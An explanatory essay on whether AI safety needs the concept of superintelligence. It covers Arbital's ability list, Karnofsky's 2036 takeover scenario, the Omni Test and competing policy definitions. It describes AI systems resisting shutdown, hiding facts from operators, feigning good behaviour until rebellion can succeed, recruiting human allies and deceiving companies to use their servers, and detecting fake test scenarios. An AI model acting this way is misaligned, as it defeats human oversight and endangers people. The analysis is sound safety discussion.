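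A doctor who may overrule an AI's diagnosis has authority over it whether or not overruling it helps. In the last row of the table of 1,000 answers, letting the person intervene reduces the number of correct answers by 40. A hospital might accept that loss because the law requires a doctor to decide, or because it isn't sure that the AI is pursuing the patient's interests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such an arrangement would last if a person had to approve every decision. They expect that the person would start approving decisions without checking them, or that the system would lose to a less safe competitor that doesn't wait for approval.

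## Does AI safety need the concept?

Paul Christiano doubts that safety researchers need a standard as demanding as relative efficiency, under which a machine makes no mistakes that people could foresee. In the discussion on Arbital, he reads the standard as roughly "smarter in every way" and argues that neither the safety problem nor an AI's economic value changes much when a system meets it. An AI that was excellent at hacking but wrote dull poetry could still empty bank accounts. He concludes that being smarter than people in every way is sufficient for many dangers but "not a necessary condition for almost anything". The standard marks only how hard it has become for people to do anything useful.

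Christiano thinks that an AI that is smarter in every way would be easier to make safe. Uneven abilities bring their own dangers. Suppose an AI is brilliant at chemistry but poor at predicting what people will mind. Told to clear a lake of weeds, it might choose a poison that also kills the fish. An AI that understood people at least as well as we do would know that its owners wanted the fish alive, but it would still have to care about what they wanted.

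Yudkowsky still finds the concept of efficiency useful for countering stories in which a brilliant machine misses something obvious, but the two barely disagree on the main point. Arbital's entry on superintelligence predicts that most alignment problems will appear before a system is fully superintelligent, and advises people to name the ability behind each problem instead of referring to superintelligence.

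Doubts about the concept needn't make anyone less worried about AI. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Christiano thought AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months and was calling for a pause.

### Naming the ability instead

Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* tries to list the abilities that matter, starting with those an AI would need to resist being switched off. It would have to know that it was a program with an off switch, and be able to work backwards from its goals to the actions that would achieve them. Neither ability has to be superhuman, since a ten-year-old who hides the remote control to keep the television on has both.

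Some of the abilities on the list have thresholds that don't depend on how clever people are, while others make sense only by comparison with us:

| Ability | Problem it could cause | Depends on the human level? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing that it has an off switch, and planning across many subjects | It resists shutdown | No |
| Predicting what other agents will think and do | It hides facts about itself from its operators | No |
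| Finding plans that we can't list in advance | It gets around rules that ban particular plans | Yes |
| Improving faster than people can respond | Several safeguards fail at once | Yes |
| Strongly superhuman engineering or persuasion | It wins a conflict from a weak starting position | Yes |

A single ability can also matter on its own. Arbital mentions an AI that could design proteins well enough to build microscopic machines. Such a system might give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone else even if it was very bad at most other things. It would not count as a superintelligence under Good's or Bostrom's definition, so a safety policy limited to superintelligence would not cover it.

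The list also lets people worry about AI without settling what intelligence is. Arbital describes an imaginary philosophy student who proves that a machine can never be "truly intelligent". The proof won't matter much if the machine is building a Dyson sphere, a vast shell of solar collectors around a star. For the same reason, Pinker's objections to general intelligence do little to weaken a list like this.

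However, the list can include only abilities that its writers have thought of, and Arbital's ends with a section marked as unfinished. A broad word covers the abilities that nobody has thought of yet. A system that learns new subjects easily might also acquire several of the abilities at about the same time, which is why general intelligence is itself on the list. An AI may have an ability without using it. For example, it may know that it has an off switch and not mind if someone presses it.

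### How many human-level AIs would be enough?

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that AI could overpower humanity without being superintelligent. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* imagines an AI, built around 2036, that can do anything a person working remotely can do, but isn't drastically more capable. It takes far more computation to train such a system than to run it. Karnofsky assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations a second for each running copy. The computation that went into training could therefore run copies for a total of

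10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds

or about 317 million years. That would be enough to run 317 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's five billion people of working age. The copies wouldn't sleep either. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time job takes up about 2,000 of them, so the copies could work as many hours as 1.4 billion employees.

Karnofsky took his framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra with very wide margins of error. The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs:

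| Operations per second for each copy | Copies running for a year | Share of working-age population |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 317 million | 6% |
| 10^15 | 32 million | 0.6% |
| 10^16 | 3.2 million | 0.06% |

The evidence since then is mixed. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of running a given AI falls at least fourfold every year, so the same budget would run at least four times as many copies a year later. But they note that more advanced systems might need much more computation. *Analysing a 2036 Takeover Scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, calls his conclusion plausible but suggests that it doesn't depend on such huge numbers. That seems right, because even the last row of the table describes a workforce larger than the United States' active and reserve forces, and each member could have the skills of a good engineer.

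The argument depends much more on the assumption that the AIs would work together. Karnofsky supposes that people "for some weird reason" keep building AIs that cooperate to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reason for later essays. Many people object that rival companies and governments would each have their own AIs, which would keep one another in check. He replies that this wouldn't help if the AIs were willing to cooperate against us, which is true but only repeats the assumption. If half of them sided with their owners, we could infer little about who would win from the total number of AIs.

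Copies of one system may cooperate more easily than people do, since they are likely to have the same goals, but they would also have the same weaknesses. A trick that beats one copy of KataGo beats the others too, and someone who discovered how to fool one of Karnofsky's AIs might be able to fool a hundred million of them.

People could also switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well until they have a real chance of success, as most rebels do before a revolution. In the meantime, they could earn money and use it, along with lies and threats, to recruit human allies who would rent servers for them. Or they could trick a company into believing that its AIs were working for it while they used its computers for their own plans. Human spies and fraudsters have done similar things on a smaller scale, so this doesn't require superhuman ability. But the AIs would have to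 keep a secret among millions of conspirators, and a few might get caught early. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but doubts that people would respond in time.

It is also debatable whether Karnofsky's argument avoids superintelligence. If hundreds of millions of human-level AIs could together overpower civilization, they would be a good example of what Bostrom calls a collective superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues likewise allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. Karnofsky's argument shows that the danger doesn't require any single mind to be much smarter than a person, so policymakers can't wait for proof that quality superintelligence is possible before they act. It doesn't show that AI safety can do without the concept in every form.

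### Planning for an opponent without limits

Developers who trace each problem to a particular ability may rely too heavily on an AI's missing abilities to keep it safe. A company might let an AI pursue a dangerous goal because the AI has no internet connection, or ban only the harmful plans its engineers can think of. Arbital warns that a capable AI will tend to respond to a ban with the nearest plan that nobody has banned. If it is forbidden to email customers false claims, for example, it might post them on a website.

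In *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes the Omni Test for finding flaws in an AI's design. Suppose an AI suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would then do something terrible, only ignorance or lack of power had been holding it back. Yudkowsky would treat this as a bug in the design, even if the AI was never likely to become so powerful.

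He compares it with a fault in rocket software. If NASA discovered that a rare alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's software and make the engines explode, it would be concerned even if the next alignment were a century away. Software that would blow up a rocket in even one situation has something wrong with it, and the same mistake may show up in more ordinary conditions.

Engineers who worry that an AI will suddenly become more capable could watch it and pause it if they see anything unusual, but this works only if the AI improves slowly enough for somebody to react. They could instead design the AI to stop by itself whenever it gains a new ability and wait for a person's approval. This design does better on the Omni Test because it doesn't depend on how fast the AI improves. For similar reasons, Yudkowsky prefers a list of permitted plans to a list of forbidden ones. If the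 AI discovers a million new options, a list of forbidden plans will probably miss most of them, while a list of permitted plans excludes them all until somebody adds them.

Yudkowsky doesn't object to physical barriers. Engineers might still put the computer in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, in case the AI tries to communicate in ways they haven't approved. But he regards the cage as a second line of defence, after building an AI that doesn't try to escape.

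None of this requires believing that an omniscient or omnipotent machine is possible. Many trains brake automatically if the driver lets go of a handle, and their designers didn't need to think that drivers often faint. We can even state the test without mentioning an omniscient or omnipotent machine. We remove from the argument for a design's safety every claim that the AI will never discover a certain fact or gain a certain power. If the argument no longer works, safety depends on a guess about the AI's limits. Pinker is right to mock forecasts of an all-knowing, all-powerful machine, but here the machine is only a test case.

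A design could pass the Omni Test and still be dangerous. An AI might be designed to do whatever its owner would approve of if the owner knew all the consequences. It would never get this wrong with unlimited knowledge, but with slightly more knowledge than a person and far more power, it might make a confident and disastrous mistake. One reader of Arbital's list complained that Yudkowsky switches between extremely powerful AIs and those that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, although many of the hardest problems arise with the latter. The reader wanted safeguards that work across the whole range, but the Omni Test covers only the extremely powerful end.

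The test is also hard to apply to today's AI systems. It suits a program whose goals somebody has written down, but a large language model's goals emerge from training, so its developers can't read the code to find out what it would do with unlimited power. They can put it in situations that appear to offer more power than it normally has, but the model may detect that these situations aren't real.

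### Fatalism and distraction

Some critics think the concept encourages people to give up. They argue that if a superintelligence has thoughts we could never understand, we can't hope to outwit it, so we can only pray that it is friendly or prevent anyone from building it. They would rather talk about machines that have familiar faults but act faster and control more than any person does. In the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, for example, the computer HAL 9000 turns on its crew after receiving orders to make their mission succeed and to hide the mission's purpose from them. HAL didn't need to be a genius to do this, and more careful engineers could have noticed that its orders conflicted.

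This is good advice about HAL, but the case for fatalism depends on a very strong version of the concept, in which we can know nothing useful about a better mind. We may be able to shape a superintelligence's goals even if we can't predict its moves. Yudkowsky's test starts from the most extreme machine imaginable and ends with practical advice about pause buttons and lists of permitted plans. Many of the people who talk most about superintelligence also campaign for laws and treaties, which suggests they haven't given up. The word may discourage others, but critics would need evidence about how people react to it to show this.

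Matt O'Shaughnessy worries more about what governments will do. In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (2023), an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, O'Shaughnessy applies Christiano's logic to politics, points out that AI can spread disinformation and widen inequality without being superintelligent, and concludes that governments should concentrate on the harms already visible.

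One of his examples is the set of voluntary promises the White House negotiated with AI companies in 2023. They applied only to models more powerful than any that then existed, so they did little about the unreliable systems companies were already selling. He also feared that belief in an imminent superintelligence would lead governments to accept very costly measures, such as harsher restrictions on trade with China or licences that small companies couldn't afford. Once AI becomes a matter of national security, he argued, officials discuss it in places such as the G7, where civil rights groups and poorer countries have little influence.

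Some of the technical doubts behind O'Shaughnessy's article now look weaker. He wrote that in the discoveries then credited to AI, human scientists had done the ingenious part by turning old problems into a form that AI could handle. Three years later, dozens of copies of Claude checked Fermat's Last Theorem with hardly any mathematical help while they worked. His complaint about wasted attention weakens as superintelligence becomes more likely, but his concern about who takes part in the discussion doesn't depend on any forecast. If superintelligence is close, there is even more reason to consult the people whose lives it would change.

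Naming particular abilities would ease some of the conflict over priorities. A rule requiring companies to test how well their models can break into computer networks would be useful against criminals today and against a superintelligence later. Lawmakers could adopt it without agreeing on which danger is more serious.

### Where would anyone draw the line?

The AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress, uses a series of milestones instead of one. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz puts the chance a little below 50%. AI reaches this milestone roughly when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that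 a "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" (TED-AI), which would be at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028.

No company is likely to stop using all its human researchers as a test, but smaller experiments are possible. Epoch's contest between two AI models and a recent human training technique was one. But even a narrower milestone can be hard to measure. The project also defines an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would value more than all its human programmers. It used to forecast when this would arrive from METR's measurements of how long a coding task AI can complete, based on the time the task takes a person. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite length would.

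The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) makes TED-AI easier to test. The system must be able to fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. An inspector could pick 200 such jobs at random and check whether the AI can do about 190 of them. But this test is less demanding than the definition it is meant to capture. Most remote workers are not the world's best at their jobs, and leading scientists make up far less than 5% of them, so an AI could pass without being able to replace any leading scientist.

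The project's highest milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which must exceed the best human at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best human and the median professional. The project measures these gaps in standard deviations on a bell curve. If the best person at a task is one in a million, they are 4.75 standard deviations above the median. The ASI must then be 9.5 above that person, or about 14.3 above the median. Only about one person in 10^46 would be that good, and about 10^11 people have ever lived, so the project suggests imagining an endless supply of parallel Earths to draw people from. That makes the definition precise, but nobody could use it to test a machine.

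Campaigners and lawmakers have chosen other definitions. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It doesn't specify whether "all humans" means each person separately or everyone working together, or how to measure "significantly".

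US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill in September 2025 that sets a lower standard for superintelligence. The AI only has to match people at most tasks, but it must also be able to work by itself for long periods and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. A draft treaty accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book defines superintelligence solely by the ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

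| Definition | Whom the AI must match or beat | At what | Could anyone tell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | All humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Only if someone chose the tasks and the margin |
| Senate bill | People, without saying which | Most tasks, plus independence and self-modification | Partly, by testing |
| Draft treaty | Humanity as an opponent | Destroying humanity | Not safely |
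| Superhuman AI Researcher | The best AI researchers without AI | AI research | Roughly, by experiment |
| TED-AI | Top experts | Virtually all cognitive tasks, tested on remote jobs | Yes, at great expense |
| ASI | The best humans, by a set margin | Virtually all cognitive tasks | No |

The draft treaty's definition fits the danger exactly, but testing for it directly would be reckless. The treaty therefore limits computation, which inspectors can measure, by banning any training that uses more than 10^24 operations. The Senate bill also uses a computation threshold, and applies to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

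With a limit like this, a company can know in advance what it may do, which none of the definitions in the table make possible. But the performance it permits rises over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given level of performance at least threefold every year. After four years at the threefold rate, 10^24 operations would achieve what now takes 81 times as many. At sixfold a year, their higher estimate, it would be about 1,300 times as many. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty also restricts research on better algorithms.

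The differences between the definitions could matter very soon. Suppose that in 2027 a company builds a TED-AI that equals the best experts at everything but doesn't surpass them. Mowshowitz would call it a superintelligence. Keep the Future Human's campaigning essay *What are AGI and superintelligence?* would call it "full" AGI and reserve "superintelligence" for something beyond it. Genewein and colleagues would place it between AGI and superintelligence.

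A company could argue that the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence doesn't apply to its system, because the system doesn't significantly outperform the best people at anything. Yet with enough computers the company could run millions of copies, which would meet every condition of Karnofsky's scenario except that the AIs decide to cooperate against us. To close this gap, the ban would have to cover what all the copies can do together, or list specific abilities that no system may have.
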